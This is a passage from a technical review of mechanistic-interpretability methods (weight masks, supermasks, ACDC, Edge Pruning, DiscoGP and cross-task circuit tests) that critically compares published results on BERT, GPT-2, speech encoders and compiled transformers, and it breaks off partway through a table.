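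The subnetwork did better than the perceptron on the pre-trained model in all three tasks. According to the paper's abstract, it also did worse on random models, as a good probe should, but the table only partly supports this. The difference is large for named entities when all weights are random (30.8 against 53.3), small for dependency parsing, and reversed for parts of speech. Even so, the subnetwork scores far higher on pre-trained BERT than on a fully random one. The high part-of-speech score with a random encoder is not surprising, since a word's embedding already contains a lot of information about its usual part of speech.

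Cao and colleagues also tried much coarser masks. With one binary entry per weight matrix, 72 in total, the subnetwork still did well on part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing. Seventy-two binary choices can encode very little grammar, so most of the ability must have come from BERT's weights and the final layer.

The masks also showed that the surviving weights for parts of speech were in the lowest layers, those for dependency parsing were higher, and those for named entities were highest. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a classifier on each layer's activations. In the model with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly over the layers, which makes it more likely that the order in BERT comes from pre-training and not from the search. The RoBERTa studies have no such control for the positions of their masks.

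### Finding a skill or creating one

A trained mask can also give a network a skill that its weights were never trained for. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained masks for image classifiers with fixed random weights. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing and 97.7% for ordinary training of the same network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they reached 65.4%, compared with 75.4% for trained weights. Zhou and colleagues call these masks supermasks and describe masking as a form of training, because setting a weight to zero changes it. The masks that worked best tended to remove weights that training would have moved towards zero anyway.

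Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got much further with larger networks. They kept 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50, and the resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of doing the task well, the probability that none of N subnetworks does so is roughly (1 − q)^N. This approaches zero as N grows, and N doubles with every added weight. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found supermasks in transformers too. In random transformers with fixed pre-trained embeddings, they found subnetworks that reached 98% and 92% of a trained model's score on two translation benchmarks.

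In these experiments, everything the network learned about the task is in the mask (for translation, in the mask and the embeddings). A high score from a masked network therefore does not by itself show that its weights already contained the skill.

The random copies of BERT partly answer this objection, but only for masks over neurons. The supermasks had an entry for every weight. Such a mask for BERT would have about 85 million entries, over a thousand times as many as the neuron mask, and could probably create much more. The sparse grafts in RoBERTa are closer to the neuron masks in how much information they can hold. There are about 2^125,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million, so the choice can hold about 125,000 bits. That is of the same order as a neuron mask and hundreds of times less than an unrestricted weight mask.

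A random network is also a weak control, because it has no useful parts. Cao and colleagues cite work by Mallya and colleagues, who taught an ImageNet-trained network new tasks by masking its weights. A mask could similarly assemble a part-of-speech tagger from features that BERT learned for other purposes. One could test for this by giving pre-trained BERT a task with arbitrary labels, a control that Hewitt and Liang had already proposed for ordinary probes.

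If the model can already do the task, removing the selected weights is a better test. Removing them should do little harm if the mask had created a new route to the answer, because the model's own route would remain. In the LSTM of Csordás and colleagues, removing the selected weights stopped the network from computing the first sum but not the second, so the network must have been using those weights. This test can't be applied to BERT because BERT does not produce part-of-speech tags without fine-tuning. With a fine-tuned model, one could undo only the selected changes and see whether the skill disappears.

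### ACDC and masks on nodes

Researchers looking for circuits start with a behaviour that the model already shows. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the long series of patching experiments that researchers had previously run by hand to find circuits. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), works through the model's edges one at a time, without training anything.

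1. The researcher supplies prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted prompt to go with each one, and a threshold τ.
2. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and goes to the output node.
3. For each edge into that node, it replaces the activation passing along the edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output distribution is from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
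4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, the edge is removed for good. Otherwise it stays.
5. The algorithm moves to the next node back towards the input and repeats steps 3 and 4.

The test in step 4 is

KL(full model ‖ circuit without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ circuit so far) < τ

A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), summarises the rule as removing an edge if patching it changes the output measure by less than τ in either direction. The original rule instead keeps an edge only if patching it raises the divergence by at least τ. It also tests each edge after removing the edges that failed earlier tests, so the result can depend on the order of the tests.

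In one example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm is worse at finding components that push against the right answer. In another task, it recovered them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that the earlier study of that task had not reported.

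Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to find circuits because they wanted a trained mask to compare with ACDC. They dropped the trained final layer, since GPT-2 already produces the answer, and replaced the task loss with the KL divergence from the full model's output. They also moved the mask from weights to activations, with one entry for each node. When an entry is zero, the node's activation on the corrupted prompt replaces its normal one.

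Setting all the weights that write a head's output to zero has the same effect as setting the output itself to zero. A weight mask that keeps or removes whole components is therefore equivalent to a mask on nodes that replaces removed activations with zero. The two differ when the weight mask selects only some of the weights inside a component, or when the node mask replaces activations with ones from another prompt. A mask on nodes can't remove one connection on its own, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two surviving nodes as part of the circuit.

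Masks on nodes can create behaviour too. Conmy and colleagues took a small model that continues repeated sequences, destroyed this ability by shuffling some of the weights, and searched the damaged model for circuits that would reproduce the original model's output. Every method did much worse than on the intact model, but the node mask made some progress when masked activations were replaced with zero, and less when they were replaced with activations from a corrupted prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that the node mask is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

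### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, trained a mask with one entry per edge. The ordinary residual stream makes this difficult, because once the model has added a head's output to it, every later component receives that output. Edge Pruning therefore uses a disentangled residual stream, which keeps the outputs in a list and lets each component add up its own version:

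input to component i = sum over earlier components j of [m_ji · y_j + (1 − m_ji) · ỹ_j]

Here y_j is component j's output on the prompt, ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt, and m_ji is the mask entry for the edge from j to i. When every entry is one, the sum is the ordinary residual stream. Setting only m_ji to zero means that component i receives ỹ_j instead of y_j, while every other component still receives y_j. Storing the list takes a lot of extra memory.

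The model's weights stay frozen, and the mask entries follow the hard-concrete distribution. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a term that pulls the number of edges towards a target. Low densities were hard to reach with masks on edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask that can switch off all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

| Method | One mask entry covers | An unselected part becomes | The masked model has to match |
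|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | A weight | Its base value | Task labels |
| Module masks | A weight | Zero | Labels for part of the task |
| Subnetwork probing | A weight, neuron or matrix | Zero | Task labels |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | A node | Its activation on a corrupted prompt, or zero | The full model's output |
| Edge Pruning | An edge | The sender's activation on a corrupted prompt, or zero | The full model's output |

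A graft and an edge mask differ in all three respects, so if they gave different results for a fine-tuned model, the reason might be unrelated to whether weights or edges were masked. One could isolate the effect of the training target by training an edge mask on labels, or a graft on the fine-tuned model's output.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and edge attribution patching on GPT-2 small, using separate examples for the search and the test. On simple tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she", the methods performed similarly except at the lowest densities. The gap was much wider in a task where the model must identify who receives something, such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning needed 1.2% of the edges (about 400) to match the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit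 with 3.2% (about 1,050).

At a density of 3.4%, with 200 examples for the search, Edge Pruning's result diverged from the full model by 0.25 and took about 46 minutes to find. ACDC's diverged by 0.92 and took about five hours, and edge attribution patching's diverged by 3.47 and took about 21 seconds. Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning reached 0.20 in 51 minutes, while ACDC would have taken too long to run.

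Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers whose true circuits are known, because Tracr compiled their weights from short programs. One program calculates the proportion of letters so far that are x, and its circuit has 10 edges. The other reverses a list, and its circuit has 15. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly when zeros replaced the activations on removed edges, as ACDC had earlier. With corrupted activations instead, ACDC had done poorly on both. Bhaskar and colleagues also mention that the settings for the list-reversing model were tricky, and that it was easy to remove too many edges or too few. Someone studying an ordinary language model would have no known circuit to show that the settings were wrong.

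The largest test used a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama, fine-tuned to follow instructions. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". The researchers searched for one circuit with a plain instruction as the prompt and another with three worked examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
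| Circuit for instruction | 1,041 | 79.3% | 74.5% |
| Circuit for examples | 1,464 | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% | 68.3% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the edges and comes within three points of the full model on its own type of prompt, though its answer differs from the full model's about one time in ten. The two circuits share 653 edges, while two random circuits of the same sizes would share 0.4 on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

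The researchers could say much less about how that mechanism works. In one small region of the circuit for examples, a head in layer 8 attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and a head in layer 10 uses the result when the model reaches the next value. They suggest that the model may guess the value of a bracketed expression and check it later, but they did not test this. The search had reduced nearly four million edges to about a thousand, which is still too many to read as an algorithm.

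### Different circuits that pass the same test

There may also be more than one circuit to find. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three GPT-2 tasks, changing only the random seed. The circuits had almost the same size and faithfulness every time, but not the same edges. The intersection over union for pairs of circuits was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. That is far above the value of less than 0.02 expected by chance at these densities, but for two circuits of equal size it still means that 18% to 33% of the edges in each are missing from the other.

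Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate, so the output is 1 if either head sends a 1. On a prompt where both do, ACDC tests the first head's edge and removes it because the output doesn't change. The second edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing the edges in the opposite order would keep the first head instead. Each of these circuits reproduces the output perfectly but doesn't show that the model has a backup.

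This is a serious objection to treating a faithful circuit as *the* mechanism. If two circuits pass the same test, the test can't determine which one is the right explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a circuit can match the model's output perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes it.

One reply is to require completeness as well as faithfulness. In the OR gate, removing one head leaves the behaviour intact, so a circuit with one head is faithful but not complete. Only the circuit with both heads passes both tests, but in a large network more than one set of edges may pass them.

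Another reply is to check each edge in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues removed the edges of four circuits one by one, first from the circuit and then from the full model. Edges that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were related almost linearly. Some edges mattered slightly in the circuit and not at all in the full model, perhaps because the full model has backups that the circuit lacks. This check provides evidence for the most important edges in a circuit, but it can't detect important edges that the circuit left out.

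Keeping only the edges that all runs agree on may not work either. In CodeLlama, the 653 edges common to both circuits scored about 7 points lower than the instruction circuit on instruction prompts and 19 points lower than the examples circuit on example prompts, so the edges found in only one circuit evidently contributed to performance. It is unclear how many of those edges depend on the prompt type and how many on the random seed, because the published comparison has only one circuit for each prompt type. The two circuits' overlap of 0.35 is lower than the overlap between repeated runs in GPT-2, but the models and tasks are different.

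Weight masks probably have the same problem, and it may be worse. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that the expected number of subnetworks that do a task well is q times N, where N is the number of subnetworks and q is the probability that any one of them does the task well. A network large enough to contain one by chance will therefore usually contain many. Csordás and colleagues found mask training stable in a preliminary study, but their networks were small. To interpret a mismatch between a weight mask and a circuit, one would first need to repeat both searches with several seeds and measure how much each method's results vary.

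## Weight masks and circuits for the same tasks in GPT-2

The masks in the previous section came from different studies, so a difference between two of them could be due to the model, the task or the training target. DiscoGP removes most of these differences by training masks on weights, edges or both together with the same prompts and measures of success. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-2 small in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* and compared the results with those of ACDC and edge attribution patching.

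These experiments used pre-trained GPT-2 without fine-tuning it. The weight masks keep some of its weights and set the rest to zero, so they produce subnetworks rather than grafts. They show how little of GPT-2 is enough for a task, but not where fine-tuning would put a skill.

### Three losses

DiscoGP gives every weight and every edge a trainable number l. It adds random noise to l and applies a sigmoid to get the mask entry, much as subnetwork probing does. Unlike subnetwork probing, it then rounds every entry to zero or one and ignores the rounding when it calculates gradients. An edge whose entry is zero is cut and contributes nothing to the component it feeds into.

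The faithfulness loss rewards the masked model for giving the same answer as the full model. If ŷ is the full model's answer to prompt x and p is the masked model's probability for it, the loss is

−log p(ŷ | x), summed over the prompts

The completeness loss concerns what remains after removing the selected parts. DiscoGP inverts both masks, runs the remainder of the model and penalises it for preferring any of the K possible answers:

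−(1/K) · sum over answers k of log p̃(yₖ | x), summed over the prompts

Here p̃ is the remainder's probability. With two possible answers, the loss per prompt is lowest, at 0.69, when each has a probability of 50%. It rises to 2.31 when either answer, right or wrong, has a probability of 99%.

The density loss is the average of σ(l) over all weights plus the average of σ(l) over all edges. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings and about 32,500 edges, so dropping one edge lowers this loss as much as dropping about 2,600 weights. The full objective adds the three losses, with the completeness and density losses scaled by separate constants. After the search, the researchers delete edges that no longer lie on a path from input to output and components that have lost all their weights.

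### A sparse mask on a dense graph

In indirect object identification, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers scored only the choice between the two names, so guessing gives 50%. The table combines the accuracies with the node densities that Yu and colleagues reported in their 2024 version.

| Method | Weights kept | Nodes kept | Edges kept | Accuracy |
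|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight mask | 1.87% | 93.6% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Mask on whole heads and MLP layers | 71.05% | 83.9% | 100% | 99.2% |
| ACDC | 100% | 28.8% | 2.45% | 51.6% |
| Edge mask | 100% | 19.0% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Weight and edge masks together | 1.79% | 17.3% | 2.03% | 100% |

*Zeros replace everything that a method leaves out.*

The weight mask removes over 98% of the weights but hardly changes the graph, because a node disappears only when it has lost all its weights. DiscoGP splits each attention head into query, key, value and output nodes, each with about 49,000 weights in GPT-2 small. A random mask with a density of 1.87% would leave about 900 weights in each of these nodes and would almost certainly not empty any of them. The trained mask did empty a few, so the weights it keeps are more concentrated than those a random mask would keep.

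Edges are harder still for a weight mask to remove, because they have no weights of their own. The table shows 100% of edges kept because the weight mask was used without an edge mask. GPT-2 doesn't need all of them for this task, since the edge mask did it perfectly with 3%. Some of the edges that the weight mask keeps must also carry no signal, because a node with no weights sends nothing.

The spread of a weight mask over a model is therefore a poor indicator of the size of the circuit, including for the grafts in RoBERTa.

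Training the weight and edge masks together gives a selection that is sparse in both weights and edges. This shows that the two kinds of sparsity are compatible, but not that the separate searches found the same mechanism. One could test that by measuring how much of the mask trained on weights alone falls inside the circuit trained on edges alone. Yu and colleagues had both the mask and the circuit for every task but did not report this comparison.

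The separate masks do not always work equally well, either. On six tasks about grammatical agreement, the 2025 version reports accuracies of 94% to 98% for weight masks that kept between 0.26% and 3% of the weights. Edge masks scored between 50% and 88%, and joint masks scored at least 95%. One possible reason is that a component may do several things at once. An edge mask has to keep or cut the component's whole output to each receiver, while a weight mask can keep only the part that matters. But in the 2024 version, edge masks alone reached 95.5% on the two pronoun tasks with 2.87% of the edges, so the 88% they scored on those tasks in the later version is not the best the method can do.

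*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* proposes another way to examine the inside of components. The method trains masks at several levels at once, from whole blocks down to single neurons, but does not mask individual weights.

### What should replace a missing edge

ACDC's circuit scored 51.6%, hardly better than guessing, which is surprising because it was made of the edges that seemed to matter most. Edge attribution patching did little better, scoring 58.3% at an edge density of 3.48%. Both methods choose edges by patching, or by estimating its effect, but Yu and colleagues tested the circuits with zero ablation, which played no part in choosing the edges.

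The researchers give two reasons for using zeros. They want a circuit that can do the task by itself, and they argue that patching leaves too much of the original information in the parts it is supposed to switch off. As evidence, they compared each edge's normal activation with its replacement using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For indirect object identification, the average similarity was 0.943 when the replacement was an average over many prompts and 0.996 when it came from a corrupted prompt. For a completely different sentence, it was 0.597.

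These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated name with a third one, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Katie gave a drink to", so nothing in the sentence favours Mary over John. An average is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about the current one. Both replacements preserve what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. The part that differs can be small and still determine the answer. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.996 differ by about 9% of their length, which may be enough to record which name appeared twice.

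One objection to zeroing is that it pushes a model into states it never otherwise enters. Yu and colleagues attribute this objection to several groups, including Conmy and colleagues and the researchers who first mapped the circuit for this task by hand. Suppose one component adds 5 to the residual stream on every prompt, and a later component has learned to work with x + 5. The computation needs this constant, but the constant doesn't help the model choose between answers. Patching replaces a 5 with a 5, so the first component seems irrelevant. Zeroing gives the later component x, an input it may never have received in training, and its output could be nonsense.

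Whether such a component belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Choosing between zeroing and patching is much like choosing between a subnetwork and a graft. A circuit tested with zeros has to supply everything itself, as a subnetwork does, while a patched circuit still receives whatever the prompts have in common. Densities from the two kinds of test are not comparable, for the same reason that a 0.01% graft and a 1.87% subnetwork are not.

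The joint masks show that a model can work with 98% of its edges set to zero, so the objection does not rule out zeroing altogether. However, the search for those masks used zeros from the start and could keep whatever components supplied the missing constants. ACDC could not do this, so its low score can't show how much of the relevant mechanism it found.

Yu and colleagues also report a test with averages instead of zeros, which would help to show whether zeroing explains ACDC's low accuracy. DiscoGP's joint masks again reach 100% accuracy, with 2.14% of the weights and 2.49% of the edges, and ACDC again scores 51.6%. But ACDC's accuracy and density are identical to those in the test with zeros, and its two other figures are identical to ones the paper gives for an agreement task, so the row looks like a copying error. Bhaskar and colleagues provide some independent evidence that zeroing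 is not the whole explanation. They tested ACDC with corrupted activations on the same kind of prompt and also found a poor match to the full model at a density of 3.4%.

The opposite test, which removes the selected parts and keeps the rest, brought accuracy down to between 49% and 58% for every method in the table, including ACDC. GPT-2 evidently can't do the task without the edges ACDC selected. Yet this test is easy to pass when zeros replace the removed parts, because any removal that is disruptive enough will reduce a model to guessing. DiscoGP's completeness loss also trains the masks to produce this result. It would be more convincing to check whether GPT-2 can still do other tasks after the removal, but the GPT-2 study does not report such a test. Csordás and colleagues did one when they removed the weights for one sum and found that their model could still compute the other.

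### The same search on random weights

A mask can create an ability rather than find an existing one, and this risk is greater here than for the grafts in RoBERTa. Choosing 1.87% of 85 million weights can encode about 11 million bits, about 90 times as much as the choice of weights in one of those grafts. Neither version of the study includes the obvious control of running the search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

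Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) ran this control on speech models in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*. They applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two encoders that turn recordings into representations for other programs to use. Since an encoder gives no answers by itself, they added a one-layer classifier. For the control, they gave the encoder and the classifier random weights and trained only the masks.

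| Task | Encoder | Full encoder | Masked encoder | Masked random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels (15 options) | HuBERT | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3 | 85.6 | 74.3 |
| Consonants (24 options) | HuBERT | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1 | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| Keywords (11 options) | HuBERT | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 |
| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Emotions (4 options) | HuBERT | 63.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
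| | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 58.5 |

*Test accuracy in per cent. The masks on the pre-trained encoders keep 1.2% to 7.6% of the weights and 0.6% to 7% of the edges.*

Wei and colleagues report that masks on random encoders score 5 to 24 points lower on these tasks than masks on pre-trained ones, and they conclude that the search recovers something the encoders learned in pre-training. That conclusion is right but incomplete, because the random encoders also do far better than guessing. A masked random HuBERT scores 77% on vowels, where guessing would score about 7%. A masked random Wav2Vec 2.0 even beats the complete pre-trained encoder on both vowels and consonants.

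Masking the pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 improved its vowel score by 30 points, so the mask can't simply have isolated what the encoder was already doing for the classifier. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a mask can adapt a model, somewhat like fine-tuning. The classifier is probably not responsible for the improvement, since a fixed random classifier gave similar results.

GPT-2 could already do its tasks, and the search had to match GPT-2's own answers, so these experiments don't show that masks in GPT-2 create new abilities to the same extent.

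GPT-2's masks for factual knowledge, however, depend heavily on the examples used in the search. Yu and colleagues trained masks for 12 types of fact, such as which country a city is the capital of, using only prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly. The joint masks averaged 93% on the prompts used for the search but only 78% on other prompts of the same type. For capitals, the figures were 94.6% and 57.7%. The masks had partly selected what GPT-2 needed for the particular cities in the search prompts. Masks on weights alone and on edges alone had similar gaps, so the problem is not specific to weights. The researchers attribute it to facts being more dispersed in the model than grammar is.

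### Where the weights and edges lie

For factual knowledge, the joint masks keep more weights in the MLP layers than in the attention heads, particularly in the lower half of the model. In the upper layers, most of the edges they keep between MLP layers and attention heads run from an earlier MLP layer to a later head. Yu and colleagues see this as support for a two-stage account of factual recall, in which early MLP layers retrieve a fact and later heads move it to where the model uses it.

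A random mask would produce somewhat similar counts. GPT-2's MLP layers have twice as many weights as its attention heads, so an even selection would take twice as many from them. The number of possible edges also varies by type and layer. In the top layer, there are 396 possible edges from earlier MLP layers into the attention heads and 144 from heads into the MLP layer. In the bottom layer, there are 12 from the heads into the MLP layer and none into the heads from earlier MLP layers, because there are no earlier layers. The study plots the number of edges the masks keep, but supporting the two-stage account would require the share of possible edges kept.

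The concentration of weights in lower layers is more informative, because every layer has the same number of weights. But it may have little to do with facts. Wei and colleagues found that weight density fell from the early to the late layers on every speech task they tried, and they offer no explanation. This may be because errors in an early layer affect every later layer, so a search that replaces weights with zeros can remove fewer of them there.

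For indirect object identification, Yu and colleagues compared an edge mask with the circuit that earlier researchers found by patching. The edge mask kept every MLP layer and more heads in the lower layers, but left out many of the older circuit's middle and upper heads. In most layers, removing the mask's heads also did more damage than removing the older circuit's heads. The researchers conclude that the older circuit missed essential components. However, if the lower-layer components do the same thing for every prompt of this kind, patching could not have found them, for the reason given above.

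### Shared edges and shared weights

Yu and colleagues compare edge masks and weight masks on two pronoun tasks. In the gender task, GPT-2 has to continue "Katherine can't help" with "herself" instead of "himself". In the number task, it has to continue "Susan revealed" with "herself" instead of "themselves". They report that the masks for the two tasks share 18.32% of their edges but only 0.91% of their weights, measured as intersection over union. They conjecture that edges guide how a task is done while weights store the information it needs. If so, two tasks with similar sentences could use the same edges but different stored information.

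Judging the edge overlap requires the size of each circuit and the number of edges in GPT-2. A formula from Wei and colleagues gives 32,491 edges for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. The reported overlaps and shared-edge counts imply circuits of 835 edges for gender, 883 for number, and 1,105 for matching a noun to "this" or "these".

| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
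| Pronoun gender and pronoun number | 18.3% | 14 times |
| Pronoun gender and noun after "this" or "these" | 14.9% | 10 times |
| Pronoun number and noun after "this" or "these" | 16.2% | 11 times |
| Regular and irregular nouns after "this" or "these" | 21.1% | 16 times |

All four overlaps are far above chance, but the pronoun tasks share only slightly more edges with each other than with the noun task, so their similarity explains at most a small part of the overlap. Much of it may instead come from connections that GPT-2 needs for any short English sentence, especially since the search used zeros.

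The weight overlaps can't all be correct. According to the shared counts and percentages, the masks for pronoun gender and the noun task together cover about 298,000 weights, so the gender mask can't have more than that. The gender and number masks together cover about 1.94 million, so the number mask must have at least 1.64 million. But the number and noun masks together supposedly cover only 1.32 million. The 2025 version repeats these figures from 2024.

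If the 0.91% is still right, it is close to chance. Random masks with the weight densities that the 2025 version reports for the two pronoun tasks, 1.58% and 1.36%, would overlap by 0.74%. An overlap of roughly chance for weights, compared with 14 times chance for edges, would fit the conjecture about routes and contents.

We would also expect this if many sets of weights worked equally well and the search settled on a different one each time. In that case, two masks for the *same* task would also have little in common. Yu and colleagues ran each search five times but report only the average performance, so we can't tell whether this is so. Repeated runs of Edge Pruning usually shared at least half of their edges, but nobody has published a comparable figure for weight masks in GPT-2. The masks for different versions of the noun task are reported to share 5% to 6% of their weights, which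 is too much to be chance at any of the reported densities. If those percentages are right, the choice of weights is at least not completely arbitrary.

### Testing a circuit on another task

Overlap scores count every edge equally, although a few edges may do most of the work. A more direct way to compare two tasks is to use the circuit for one of them to do the other. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, did both for ten tasks in five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They used a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients at several points between the normal and the corrupted prompt, and kept the top 2.5% of edges. To test circuit B on task A, they ran the model on prompts for task A and patched every edge outside B with its value on a corrupted prompt for the same task. The result is

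faithfulness = (score with circuit B − score on corrupted prompt) / (score of full model − score on corrupted prompt)

A circuit that does no better than the corrupted prompt scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a formula | Parsing a formula | Parsing a sentence | Verb agreement |
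|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a formula | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parsing a formula | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

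*Each column is a task on which the researchers tested the circuits. "Sums" are calculations with three numbers. Parsing a formula means picking the term to calculate first, and parsing a sentence means picking the main word of its innermost phrase.*

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, although the prompts and answers look quite different. The two parsing circuits do poorly on each other's tasks, even though they analyse similar structures. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits, and that the task matters more than the prompt's vocabulary.

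The circuits may not be fully separate, however. The circuit for verb agreement, which completes phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", scores 0.24 on sums, or 40% of what the circuit for sums scores on its own task. The study doesn't test random circuits of the same size, so it is hard to say whether the 0.24 reflects shared machinery or is what any set of high-scoring edges would achieve. The transfer also goes only one way, since the circuit for sums scores zero on verb agreement.

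Some of the transfer depends on how the researchers set up the test. They normally score only the first token of an answer. When they scored complete answers, most of the language circuits did worse at parsing formulas. Fixing the density at 2.5% can also include edges in a circuit that its task does not need. The circuits for spelling out formulas were less useful for other tasks when the researchers kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

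Mondorf and colleagues faced a related problem in their string-editing model. Copying a string and copying it with the last symbol repeated give the same output except at the end, so a circuit for one task will seem to do most of the other task. They therefore also measured faithfulness only at the positions where the two correct outputs differ. The GPT-2 pronoun tasks have the same problem, because "herself" can be the right answer in both.

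Kisako and colleagues generally found low overlap between circuits, even for some pairs where one circuit could do much of the other's task. They suggest that a few important edges may support several tasks, and warn that low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms are independent. The same caution applies to the weights in GPT-2, because even if the gender and number masks share less than 1% of their weights, those shared weights could be the ones that matter most.

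Running the gender mask on the number task would show whether this is so, but Yu and colleagues tested only merged masks. When they merged the masks for two agreement tasks, the model scored between 80% and 100% on each task. Since a merged mask always includes the task's own mask, this shows only that the extra weights and edges do limited harm, not whether either mask alone would work, even partly, on the other task.

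## Fine-tuning a model whose mechanism is already known

Nobody knows exactly how GPT-2 does the tasks in the previous section, so researchers can only check one estimate of its mechanism against another. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by fine-tuning small transformers whose original mechanism they had written themselves or shaped through the pre-training data. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning builds new abilities or only changes how a model uses existing ones.

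### Compiling a counter

They made their first models with Tracr, the compiler that also supplied known circuits for testing ACDC and Edge Pruning. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes how the compiler turns a written program into transformer weights. Instructions that change the value at each position separately become MLP layers, and instructions that collect values from selected positions become attention heads. The compiler places each component in a layer after those it depends on and gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream.

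Counting the a's in a string takes one head and one MLP layer. Every string begins with a marker token. The head spreads its attention equally over the marker and all the a's, but it collects a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each a. If there are w a's, the head's output is

x = 1/(1 + w)

and the MLP layer turns this back into the count:

w = 1/x − 1

With two a's, x is 1/3 and the count is 2.

Lindner and colleagues warn that success on compiled models is only a minimum requirement for a method, partly because real models do not separate their variables as cleanly. Jain and colleagues therefore had good reason to test trained models as well. These had about 3 million parameters and learned from strings produced by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random until only letters remain. Each prompt began with tokens that named a task and a letter, such as counting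 the a's in the last 40 positions. The researchers also controlled how often each letter came up in training. Depending on the model, 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting prompts asked about b.

### A shortcut in the fine-tuning data

The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model to count b's. They planted a cue in a chosen share of the training strings by making the b's outnumber the a's by a fixed amount (one, in the grammar models). If every training string has the cue, a model can get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding the fixed amount. Test strings without the cue show whether the model does this.

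| Learning rate | Cue in fine-tuning data | Accuracy on b's, with cue | Accuracy on b's, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | Always | 100 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | Never | 96.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.01 | Always | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | Never | 1.2 | 27.2 |
| 0.001 | Always | 94.3 | 2.2 |

*Compiled model, accuracy in per cent.*

At the lowest of these learning rates, the compiled model could learn the shortcut but not how to count b's. At 0.01 it could learn either, and a few counterexamples were enough to make it count properly. It scored 97% on strings without the cue when 80% of its training strings had the cue, and 39% when 90% did.

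In the grammar models, the outcome also depended on how much practice with b the model had already had.

| Counting prompts about b in pre-training | Cue in fine-tuning data | Accuracy on a's | Accuracy on b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Never | 10.2 | 99.8 |
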